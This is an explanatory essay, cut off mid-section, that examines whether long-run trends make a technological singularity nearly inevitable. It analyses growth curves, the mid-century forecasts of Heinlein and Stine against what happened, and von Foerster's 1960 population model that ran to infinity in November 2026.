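# Is a technological singularity nearly inevitable? The argument from long-run trends

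## What would it mean for a singularity to be nearly inevitable?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technological change becomes so fast, or its products so capable, that earlier experience is little guide to what follows. One argument for expecting it is that many measures of population, economic output and technology have climbed more and more steeply over centuries, and extending the curves gives enormous values fairly soon. A few of the fitted curves reach infinity on a definite date. Writers who take these trends seriously have often concluded that a great transition is close to certain and that only its timing is open to reasonable dispute.

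In 2026 the word "singularity" appeared in investor letters and in speeches to central bankers. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) collected the statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only in its "foothills". The Collisons also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", which is fair, and without a definition it is hard to judge whether a singularity is inevitable or already under way.

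### Three things people call a singularity

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Arguments about inevitability mostly rely on three of them: a curve that reaches infinity, a horizon past which prediction fails, and the arrival of machines smarter than people.

The infinite curve comes from mathematics, where it is usually called a finite-time singularity or a vertical asymptote. Sandberg found few if any writers who consider infinite progress plausible, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in it. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there, and Ord suggests reading growth models the same way. An asymptote in 2040 would then mean that the fitted curve fails by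 2040 at the latest. It could give way to an upheaval, a plateau or a collapse.

The idea of a horizon goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster and faster. History seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In his one sentence on the subject, Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word, and he mentions no intelligent machines, fitted curve or forecast date.

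Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought machines into the idea. His web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The essay that spread the idea, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), came ten years later. It also describes a horizon, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", but it makes superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind, and that normal progress alone would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, uses the word for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one.

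Evidence for one of these senses is not automatically evidence for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about this in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that the ideas support each other in their modest versions: technology feeds on itself, minds smarter than ours would make the future strange, and such minds could improve themselves further. But the strong versions tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 assumes that the world after such AI is predictable and that such AI does nothing to speed up chip design. A forecaster who believes in an intelligence explosion has little reason to expect a smooth trend to continue through it.

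Smarter machines could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. Observers notice little until machine intelligence crosses the narrow human range, and then they are surprised.

Long-run trends could support the more modest claim that there will be a singularity-like transition. This is a shift, within years or a few decades, to a pace of technological change far beyond that of any earlier period, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the text of a speech at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark describes AI that speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace, and argues that this began in 2026. Clark's evidence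 is recent, such as AI systems that contributed core insights to long-open mathematical problems or that operate laboratory equipment, and its strength doesn't depend on long-run trends.

### The shapes of growth

The argument from trends depends heavily on what kind of curve the data follow. In a standard family of models, a measure of technology A grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects further growth. If p = 0, A gains the same amount every year, and if p = 1, it gains the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, the percentage itself rises as A rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Doubly exponential and S-shaped growth need slightly different rules.

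| Growth | Rate of change | Doubling time | On a logarithmic axis | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | Lengthens | Rises, ever more gently | No |
| Exponential | kA | Constant | Straight line | No |
| Doubly exponential | kA log A | Shrinks, but slowly | Bends upward | No |
| Hyperbolic | kA^p, with p > 1 | Shrinks by a fixed factor each time | Bends upward to vertical | Yes |
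| S-shaped (logistic) | kA(1 − A/K), with ceiling K | Nearly constant, then lengthens | Straight, then flat | No |

A quantity that doubles every 10 years reaches 1,024 times its starting value after a century and about 10^30 times after a millennium. Its curve never becomes vertical. On an ordinary chart, the point where the curve seems to bend upward depends on the scale, and it moves later if the chart covers a longer period.

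By contrast, the curve 100/(100 − t), with t in years, starts at 1 and reaches 2 at t = 50, 4 at t = 75 and 8 at t = 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century (50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100), and the curve becomes infinite at t = 100. Its growth rate rises from 1 per cent a year at the start to 2 per cent at year 50, 10 per cent at year 90 and 100 per cent at year 99.

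The exponential is ahead for nearly all of that century. By year 50 it has grown 32-fold while the hyperbola has doubled, and the hyperbola overtakes it only about five weeks before the end. To tell whether a curve is heading for infinity, an observer therefore has to look at its doubling times, because its height and the size of its recent gains are a poor guide.

Even shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity. Consider a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every 10 years, which is doubly exponential growth. It reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after 50 years, about 4.3 billion. Successive doublings take 10 years, then 5.8, then 4.2, then 3.2. They keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate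 rises without limit, but only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord gives another example that could mislead an observer. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity.

S-curves cause the opposite mistake. In the logistic case, the proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the quantity and K is its ceiling. When A is a hundredth of K, the growth rate is only 1 per cent below its initial value, so data from that stage look exponential.

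Analysts usually plot long-run trends on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the one from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line, which makes any remaining upward bend easy to spot. A hyperbola still goes vertical on the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord concludes from this that whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on the choice of units. Elo ratings in chess, for instance, are logarithms of an underlying playing strength, so when programs' ratings rise linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, and both descriptions are correct. A vertical asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of units, since it remains when a measure is replaced by its logarithm.

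### The argument in premises

The case for near-inevitability then runs like this:

1. Technological progress has accelerated over the long run.
2. Whatever caused the acceleration is still at work and will remain so.
3. No limit binds before the transition.
4. Nobody stops it, and no disaster does either.
5. So a singularity-like transition comes, and only its date is open.

Vinge's essay comes close to this form. It predicts superhuman intelligence largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and it addresses prevention in one line: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Decades earlier, the science fiction writers Robert Heinlein and G. Harry Stine had made bold forecasts from technology curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that new technologies take over as old ones level off.

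Where historical statistics are good enough, they can show whether progress has accelerated, but the answer depends on the period. A report by the funder Open Philanthropy notes that economic growth sped up over the long run but has been roughly constant since 1900. Acceleration is therefore well supported over millennia, but not for economic output over the past century. A defender of the argument has to explain why the longer record should count for more.

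No amount of data on past growth can settle whether the cause of that growth persists. That requires a theory of what the cause was and evidence that it still operates. Suppose the cause was that more people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. That loop lasts only as long as extra output leads to extra people. AI that does research might replace it with a new loop, but the evidence for that would have to come from AI research, and historical trends would add little.

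Everyone agrees that growth has limits. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, so growth that needs resources cannot stay exponential for ever. Whether limits rule out a transition depends on how high they are, which is a question for physics, engineering and the economics of research. A ceiling at twice today's capability would rule one out, while a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's capability leaves room for about ten more doublings, which may well be enough. Ord lists possible limits, from those of intelligence itself to gaps in training data, and warns that growth could stall far below the ultimate limits.

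Whether anyone stops the process depends on politics and incentives. Vinge argues that automation gives such large competitive advantages, both economic and military, that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets there first. *The Singularity* (2012), an essay on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, makes a similar argument about hostile superhuman AI. If a technology is feasible, brings strategic advantage and gives people an incentive to create it, then somebody probably will. The essay takes "inevitable" to mean unavoidable, which is different from "very likely". A transition might be very likely because many people want it, even though they could prevent it.

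In a reply to critics, Chalmers (2012) expects superintelligence to arrive within centuries unless one of a few specified defeaters prevents it. A defeater is anything that would keep an expected transition from happening, such as a disaster, a limit or a decision to stop. The claim is careful but conditional. The more defeaters it allows, the more likely it is to be true, but the less it implies about what will happen.

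The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each of them a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, is left with a 66 per cent chance that all four hold. If "nearly inevitable" means at least 95 per cent, each premise needs close to 99 per cent. These figures measure only how strongly the argument from trends supports its conclusion. The transition itself could come by another route, as in the model where machine intelligence rises in a straight line.

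### Eventually, this century, or by a date

A probability of this kind also needs a stated period, because "certain eventually", "likely this century" and "likely by 2045" are different claims. If the chance of a transition is 5 per cent in every century, the chance of at least one over a hundred centuries exceeds 99 per cent, but the chance in the present century is still 5 per cent. If each century also carries a 1 per cent chance of something that rules out a transition for good, such as human extinction, the probability that one *ever* happens drops to about 83 per cent, well short of certainty.

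Predictions of a singularity differ in how precisely they date it. Chalmers speaks of centuries. *The Singularity* sets timing aside, arguing that whether it takes a decade or a thousand years makes little difference to whether the subject deserves thought, and puts the chance of greater-than-human AI at about 0.75. Vinge gives dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A dated prediction is more informative and can be proved wrong. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 thought it more probable than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. No one did, but this doesn't refute the claim that such a machine will be built eventually, because that claim sets no deadline.

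A fitted curve can give a date for a singularity, but not the probability that growth will follow the curve until then. A close fit shows that a formula describes the past. Trend extrapolation, which continues the curve beyond the data, assumes that the same formula describes the future. Even a small error in the formula can change whether it predicts a singularity. In Ord's table of growth rates, an exponent p of 0.999 gives growth like t^1000, which is immense but finite at every date, while an exponent of 1.001 gives a vertical asymptote. Historical estimates are far too rough to distinguish between the two. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical asymptote, because faster growth later can make up for slower growth now.

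Ulam described von Neumann's use of history to forecast as "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where a formula first defines it. When such an extension exists, a small piece of the function determines the rest exactly. The early part of a historical series is not guaranteed to determine what follows. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. However, the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

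None of this justifies a probability near zero. Open Philanthropy argues that someone who distrusts every specific growth model should still give explosive growth some chance, since growth has sped up greatly before. The size of that chance is much harder to estimate, because the record contains both the long acceleration and more than a century of roughly steady growth.

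## What did Heinlein and other science fiction writers read from the curves?

Science fiction writers were making forecasts from curves of past progress decades before Vinge wrote about superhuman intelligence. Most of the dates they predicted have passed, so their forecasts are a test of trend extrapolation.

Robert Heinlein, a leading American science fiction writer, described something like a singularity in a letter of March 16, 1946. Broderick (2002), in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*, quotes the passage from a posthumous collection of letters. Heinlein saw two major possibilities. An atomic war might destroy the existing technological structure for a long time, and he could not predict the renaissance that would follow. If peace lasted instead, technical progress would be "so enormously accelerated" that only short-range predictions could be reasonably accurate.

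In this passage Heinlein describes a singularity in the sense of a horizon, twelve years before Ulam's recollection of von Neumann appeared in print. He mentions no infinite quantity or superhuman machines, and he doesn't claim that the transition is inevitable, since one of his two futures is a war that prevents it. He leaves out a third possibility closer to what came next, with no atomic war, very fast progress in some technologies and little in others.

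### Four ways to continue a curve

A few years later Heinlein made the kind of long-range forecast his letter had warned against. Between September 1949 and January 1950 he wrote an article about the year 2000 on assignment for *Cosmopolitan*. The magazine rejected it, according to The Heinlein Archives' *Pandora's Box*. *Galaxy* (1952), a science fiction monthly, printed it in February 1952 as "Where To?".

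The article includes a graph with a solid line for the past century, which Heinlein calls "the curve of human achievement". The line stands for the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientific and technical workers, the miles an average person travels in a year, advances in communication and mathematics, and the growth of knowledge. These have no common unit. The graph also has no numbers, as a reviewer noted in Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, so the line is a sketch of Heinlein's view of history that nobody could check against data.

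Four dotted lines continue it into the future. The first is flat, and Heinlein associates it with a patent official who supposedly quit because everything had already been invented. The second runs into diminishing returns. The third is a straight line at the present rate, which he thought only "very daring minds" would predict. The fourth keeps getting steeper, and Heinlein calls it correct because he sees "no reason, mathematical, scientific, or historical" to expect any of the others. He concludes that the next fifty years will bring at least eight times as much change as the last fifty.

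A quantity that grows exponentially by only about 4 per cent a year doubles every 16.7 years, so it gains eight times as much in each half-century as in the one before. The fourth line could therefore be an ordinary exponential, and Heinlein gives no way to tell it apart from a curve that becomes vertical.

His reason for choosing that line is also weak. Not knowing of a cause for a slowdown is evidence against one only to the extent that the forecaster has looked where the causes would be, for instance in the physics of rockets or the difficulty of medical research. Heinlein himself describes two possible causes of a slowdown later in the article. Many scientists now worked in secret, which leading researchers considered disabling. Knowledge was also piling up in such disorder that it might take a lifetime to find two known facts and derive from them a third that was urgently needed. He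 called this the "Crisis of the Librarian" and thought it the greatest crisis of the age. Either problem could produce diminishing returns. But he also expected electronic "brains" to speed up technical progress the way a war does.

The shape of the curve also depends on where it starts. *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), a blog post about the article, dates the start of the curve to 1900, just after a great burst of invention. If Heinlein had started two decades earlier, the smooth acceleration would have disappeared. The post also argues that the years after 1945 brought several steep S-curves at once, so people living through them naturally felt they were on an exponential.

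Heinlein derived rules for forecasting from the fourth line. He thought that common-sense predictions are always too timid and that "cautious predictions are sure to be wrong". His boldest rule was that "the more extravagant a prediction sounds, the more likely it is to come true". This can't be true in general. A city on Mars is a more extravagant prediction than a human landing on Mars, but it can't be more likely, since nobody can live in the city without landing first. It could still be true that people's sense of what is plausible lags so far behind events that forecasters should distrust it. Heinlein's own predictions give some evidence on this milder claim.

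### How the predictions for 2000 turned out

Heinlein listed 19 things he predicted would happen and nine he thought people would not get soon, if ever. He revisited the list in 1966 and again in 1980, when he wrote that his update contained "the usual weasel-worded excuses as to why I guessed wrong".

The science fiction writer John C. Wright reprinted most of these comments and graded the predictions in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* (2007). The sample below includes plenty of misses because a list of successes proves nothing, as L. Sprague de Camp pointed out in the same issue of *Galaxy*. Reviewing the forecasts of Victorian novelists, he noted that anyone who makes enough guesses will get some right by luck.

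| Prediction for 2000 | Heinlein's later comments | Situation in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone fits in a handbag; the house phone records messages and transmits pictures | 1980: "trivial and timid" | Mobile phones and voicemail were common, video calls rare |
| Contraception and disease control transform relations between the sexes | 1966: tempted to call it fulfilled | Largely right |
| Humanity does not destroy itself | Stood by it both times | Right |
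| Communism vanishes, but no world state appears | 1966: stood by it. 1980: saw almost no way for it to collapse within 20 years | The Soviet bloc had collapsed; communist parties still ruled China and a few other countries |
| Humanity has explored the solar system, and the first starship is under construction | Stood by it both times | Probes had visited every planet except Pluto; no person had gone beyond the Moon; no starship |
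| Within 15 years, new technology makes every existing house obsolete | 1966: "I fell flat on my face." 1980: still there | Wrong |
| Medicine conquers cancer, the common cold and tooth decay | 1980: kept it, with qualifications | Wrong |
| Travel at 1,000 mph for a cent a mile is commonplace | 1966: hedged because of inflation | Concorde flew faster than that, at luxury prices |
| Explorers find intelligent life on Mars | 1966: "looks pretty silly", but not yet withdrawn | Wrong |
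| Fish and yeast are the main sources of protein, and beef is a luxury | 1966: hedged a little. 1980: doubted all population forecasts | Wrong |

Wright set out to defend Heinlein against a harsher critic, and he grades generously. For example, he gives interplanetary travel a B because robot probes have made the trip. Even so, only five of the 19 positive predictions get an A or a B, while five get a C and nine get a D or an F.

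The clearest technological success is the pocket telephone, a prediction Heinlein thought timid. The extravagant predictions, such as Martians and a starship, failed. So did much of the domestic scene that opens his article, in which a flying cab brings a visitor to a house whose garden stays warm under a plastic bubble, and an elderly aunt has retired to the Moon for the low gravity. Heinlein apologised that this scene was so timid that it belonged to the flat first line or, at most, the second. Transport and housing have advanced less than he predicted in what he regarded as a forecast of stagnation. He may have been too cautious about information technology, since none of the 19 predictions describes a home computer or anything like the internet.

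His list of things that would not come did much better. It consists of time travel, faster-than-light travel, control of telepathy, transmission of matter by "radio", manlike robots with manlike reactions, the creation of life in a laboratory, a real understanding of thought, scientific proof of survival after death and a permanent end to war. None had arrived by 2000. Wright marks the list down to a B because it was so easy, which is fair for time travel but less so for the robots. Heinlein could not use the steepening curve to decide which list an item belonged on. He expected physicists to be working hard on the control of gravity but ruled out matter transmission, and he must have relied on his sense of the physics to separate the two.

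### Stine's vertical curves

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, put numbers on the steepening curve in his May 1961 essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In a long excerpt from it, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he explains how to construct a trend curve and then follows several to infinity.

Stine had good reason to distrust cautious experts. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine himself guessed 1967. Yuri Gagarin went into orbit in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Expert forecasts later improved, though. In January 1960, *Look* again consulted well-informed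 sources and correctly predicted people in orbit by the end of 1961 and a Moon landing between 1967 and 1969.

Stine's main example was the top speed of human travel. A runner in 30,000 BC could reach about 10 mph, and a rider in 2000 BC about 30. Ships reached about 40 mph by 1800, a train 128 mph in 1905, and aircraft 500 mph in the late 1930s. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind took over each time, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. By his figures, top speed doubled about every 60 years between 1800 and 1905, and about every 17 years from then until the late 1930s. If we add Gagarin's orbital speed of roughly 17,500 mph, top speed doubled every four or five years after that.

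The US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research drew this curve in 1953 to persuade people that spaceflight was close. By Stine's account, its officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and, shortly afterwards, escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth for good. Sputnik went up on schedule, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959. Kevin Kelly retells the story in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* and stresses that the curve somehow included the secret work of Soviet engineers.

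This was an impressive forecast, though the accounts of it were written after the event. Kelly exaggerates when he adds that none of the technology existed in 1953. German V-2 rockets had flown at more than 3,000 mph in the 1940s, and engineers in both countries were developing larger ones. The 1953 forecast only required known machines to become about five times faster, while Stine's next forecast depended on something entirely unknown.

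He had noticed that the speed curve bent upward even on semi-logarithmic paper, so growth had been faster than exponential. He then plotted speed on a logarithmic scale against time on a reversed logarithmic scale, and the curve still turned upward. This second test is less informative than it looks, because a reversed logarithmic scale counts back from a chosen end date, and a simple hyperbola is straight on such paper only if its asymptote falls exactly on that date. If the asymptote comes earlier, the same hyperbola bends upward. The first test doesn't prove that there is an asymptote, since doubly exponential growth would also bend upward on semi-logarithmic paper.

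Stine nevertheless concluded that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982, and worried that this might be too conservative. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would do it. Since staying on the curve required a major scientific breakthrough, he inferred that one must be coming, probably within a few years. But the curve had risen because of earlier breakthroughs, which did not guarantee another.

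In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph on the way back from the Moon. That was only half a doubling above Gagarin's speed, and about 0.004 per cent of the speed of light. In April 2026 the Artemis II capsule returned from its trip around the Moon at nearly 25,000 mph, according to Space Daily's *The Artemis II rocket and spacecraft took nearly 12 hours to crawl* (2026). If this beat the Apollo 10 record at all, it did so by less than 1 per cent after almost 57 years. Space Daily's *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth* (2026) reports that the same flight broke the distance record Apollo 13 had held since 1970. The margin was less than 2 per cent. Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024 by falling close to the Sun, but that is less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

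Stine claimed that all trend curves were rising like this one and would go vertical before 2000. None did, though they departed from his prediction in different ways.

On his energy curve, a single person would command the Sun's entire output by 1981. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 20 trillion times the 2 × 10^13 or so watts that all of humanity uses today.

His life expectancy curve implied that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. World life expectancy has risen from about 66 years in 2000 to about 73, a gain of about a quarter of a year per year. For people to stop dying of old age, remaining life expectancy would have to grow by at least a year per year. The literal prediction has already failed, because some people born after 2000 have died of disease. A weaker version could still come true, because the oldest of that generation are in their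 mid-twenties and researchers have decades to learn how to treat ageing before they grow old.

On population, he expected the planet to run out of room early in the twenty-first century, but growth slowed instead.

Stine came closest with computers. He put the human brain at four billion neural circuits and thought engineers might build as many into a computer, or a group of linked computers, by 1970. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had only about 2,300 transistors. But if every memory cell counts as a circuit, the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had more than four billion, so the forecast came true about 15 years late, a much smaller error than being wrong by a factor of trillions. His figure for the brain was too low, since modern estimates give about 86 billion neurons, and a transistor or memory cell does far less than a neuron.

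### Why speed stalled while circuits multiplied

Doubling the speed of a moving object quadruples its energy. The fuel a rocket needs rises even faster with speed, because the rocket has to carry that fuel. Each time its final speed increases by the speed of its exhaust, its launch mass must grow by a factor of about 2.7. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. To reach even 1 per cent of the speed of light, such a rocket would need a launch mass more than 10^289 times its final mass, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Other engines would do better, but not well enough to meet Stine's forecast. A 100-tonne ship at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would carry about a thousand times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year.

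The Apollo and Artemis speeds are so similar because a capsule falling back from the Moon hits the atmosphere at close to Earth's escape velocity, however modern its engines are. To go much faster, a crew would need a more distant destination or much more fuel, and someone would have to pay for it. Arthur C. Clarke, in a passage quoted by Arsov (2025), admitted that he and other advocates of spaceflight had overestimated the time it would take and underestimated the cost. He wrote that they would have given up hope if they had known in the 1930s that it would take billions of dollars. Governments paid during the race to the Moon, but NASA's share of the US federal budget then fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s.

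Circuits improve in almost every way as they get smaller. If engineers halve the width and length of a transistor, four fit where one did before, and each switches faster and uses less energy. Kelly reports a calculation by the engineer Carver Mead that a chip's efficiency rises with the cube of the reduction in size, so halving its dimensions makes it eight times as efficient. Kelly argues that exponential progress is common where engineers work with very small things, because energy hardly matters there, and rare where they build bigger or faster machines, because the energy needed grows with size and speed. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, joked that an airliner that had improved like a chip would be the size of a shoebox and would circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel.

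Shrinking also has a limit, at the size of atoms, but engineers in 1961 were very far from it. The number of transistors on a chip then grew roughly exponentially for decades, so even this favourable curve did not become vertical. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports faster-than-exponential growth in the longer record, but computing power still did not become infinite before 2000.

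A careful observer could have foreseen some of this. In August 1965, four years before the Apollo 10 record, the biophysicist John Platt correctly identified the plateau. He asked how much longer the speed of travel could keep accelerating, and answered that "it is finished". Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, reasoned that a traveller at about 17,000 mph is in orbit, and that faster travel would change society much less once jets had brought almost every place on Earth within a day's journey.

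Platt was less successful with computers. They had become roughly 100,000 times better in 20 years, and he doubted that this would happen again in the next 20. He was right about the raw speed of the fastest machines, which grew about a thousandfold by 1985. But he also thought that a natural limit was near, because signals between the parts of a computer cannot travel faster than light. That limit exists, but it was much further away than he thought. Shrinking the parts brought them closer together and so pushed the limit back, and today's largest computers are more than a hundred billion times as fast as those of 1965.

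### A late curve, or one that has already bent?

The Australian writer Damien Broderick discussed Stine's forecasts in *The Spike* (1997). The title is his term for the singularity, which he expected around the middle of the twenty-first century. In an excerpt he posted to a mailing list, Broderick (1997) calls Stine's trends "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He points out that runners keep breaking records, but nobody concludes that one of them will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second.

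Broderick also recalls the futurist FM-2030, who in 1973 foresaw faxes, satellite phones and something like the internet. FM-2030 also hoped for dramatic delays in ageing by 1985 and expected artificial moons that would control the tides. His successes were in communications and his failures elsewhere, much as in Heinlein's list.

Broderick didn't give up on the singularity. He thought that Stine had applied the principle "if this goes on" too trustingly, or perhaps to provoke, but that many trends would continue until they had changed humanity for ever. A year earlier, Broderick (1996) had suggested that a plausible future might resemble Stine's projections, but 50 or 100 years later. He was replying to a post by Gregory Sullivan, who had checked the predictions one by one. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, called them wildly inaccurate in places but allowed that Stine might be more right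 than wrong in overall outline. Broderick also asked Stine, who answered only that science fiction was "STILL too conservative".

Most of these forecasts would still fail with an extra century. Infinite speed is impossible however long we wait. Even humanity's total energy use, growing by 2 per cent a year, would take about 1,500 years to match the output of the Sun. To do so within a century, it would have to double every two or three years. In computing, however, a delay of 15 years made up for the error. Broderick needs reasons to think that the trends behind his own date are more like the number of circuits than the speed of travel, but he gives none in this excerpt.

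The science fiction writer Terry Bisson reached the opposite conclusion in an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, arguing that the singularity has already happened and the curve is flattening into an S. He traces the curve back 500 years to the printing press and says it steepened slowly until the 1850s, then shot up around 1900. His evidence is his mother's life. She grew up in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, and first heard the singer Caruso on a wind-up record player. In middle age she flew to New York in three hours, and shortly before her death her daughter phoned her from Thailand. Since then, he argues, engineers have only refined what she already knew, so that a Boeing 777 is a better DC-3 and an iPod a better record player.

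Bisson is measuring how far technology changes daily life, which is reasonable to care about but hard to plot. His case is strong for travel, where the record of human speed supports him. For computing, he has to argue that enormous gains no longer make much difference, and his reason is that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". The AI systems Clark describes have proved that wrong by contributing core insights to long-open mathematical problems. Whether technological progress as a whole has flattened then depends on how much weight computing gets against transport, energy and medicine. Heinlein avoided that choice by drawing his graph without units.

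## Why did two thousand years of population data point to infinity in November 2026?

World population is a cleaner test of trend extrapolation than Heinlein's graph, which had no units, or Stine's speed curve, which joined runners, ships and rockets, because it is a single quantity that scholars have estimated for the past two thousand years. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to such estimates and extended it until it became infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

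Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors were his students. He was also a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and that background is relevant to what he meant by the forecast.

### When more people means faster growth

Population models usually start with dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals, t is time and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. But in a limited environment, a larger population means more competition for food, so biologists often let a fall as N rises. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, produces the logistic S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

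Von Foerster and his students suspected that people are different because they communicate. Individuals who communicate can form coalitions, and eventually the whole population may act like a single player in a game against nature. Each extra person makes the coalition more capable, living conditions improve, and a rises with N. They tried the formula

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are positive constants. (This k is an exponent, unlike the k in the earlier table of growth curves, and the K below is not a ceiling.) Putting it into dN/dt = aN gives

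dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is a date that comes from the constant of integration. The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t₀, and the left-hand side can only be zero if N is infinite. If τ stands for the years left until t₀, solving for N gives

N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k here, which is above 1 for every positive k. So the assumption about cooperation guarantees a vertical asymptote, however weak the benefit of cooperation is. Fitting the model to data can only estimate when the asymptote comes.

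The growth rate in this model is k/τ. If k is close to 1, the curve has nearly the same shape as the earlier example 100/(100 − t), and each doubling of the population takes about half the remaining time.

### How good was the fit?

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped figures that seemed to be copies of one another and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest squared errors, gave these values:

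- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical error was about 7 per cent. Since k is almost 1, the percentage growth rate is nearly proportional to population, and the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the error band of five and a half years on either side is too wide to support naming a day. The date 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November, but the band runs from May 2021 to May 2032. Moving the asymptote to the end of the band doesn't make the forecast plausible, because with the other values unchanged the formula gives more than 30 billion people today.

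The date was even more uncertain than the wide band suggests, because a later date with a larger exponent can fit about as well. In the interactive model on the page *End of the world in 2026?*, a date around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a similar exercise by Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000, tried asymptotes in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

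The curve is also unreliable for early dates. It gives about 95 million people at the start of the first century, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. Extended further back, it gives the absurd result that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe began. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges this and explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past. The assumption might also lose its meaning in the future.

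### An extrapolation of only 4 per cent

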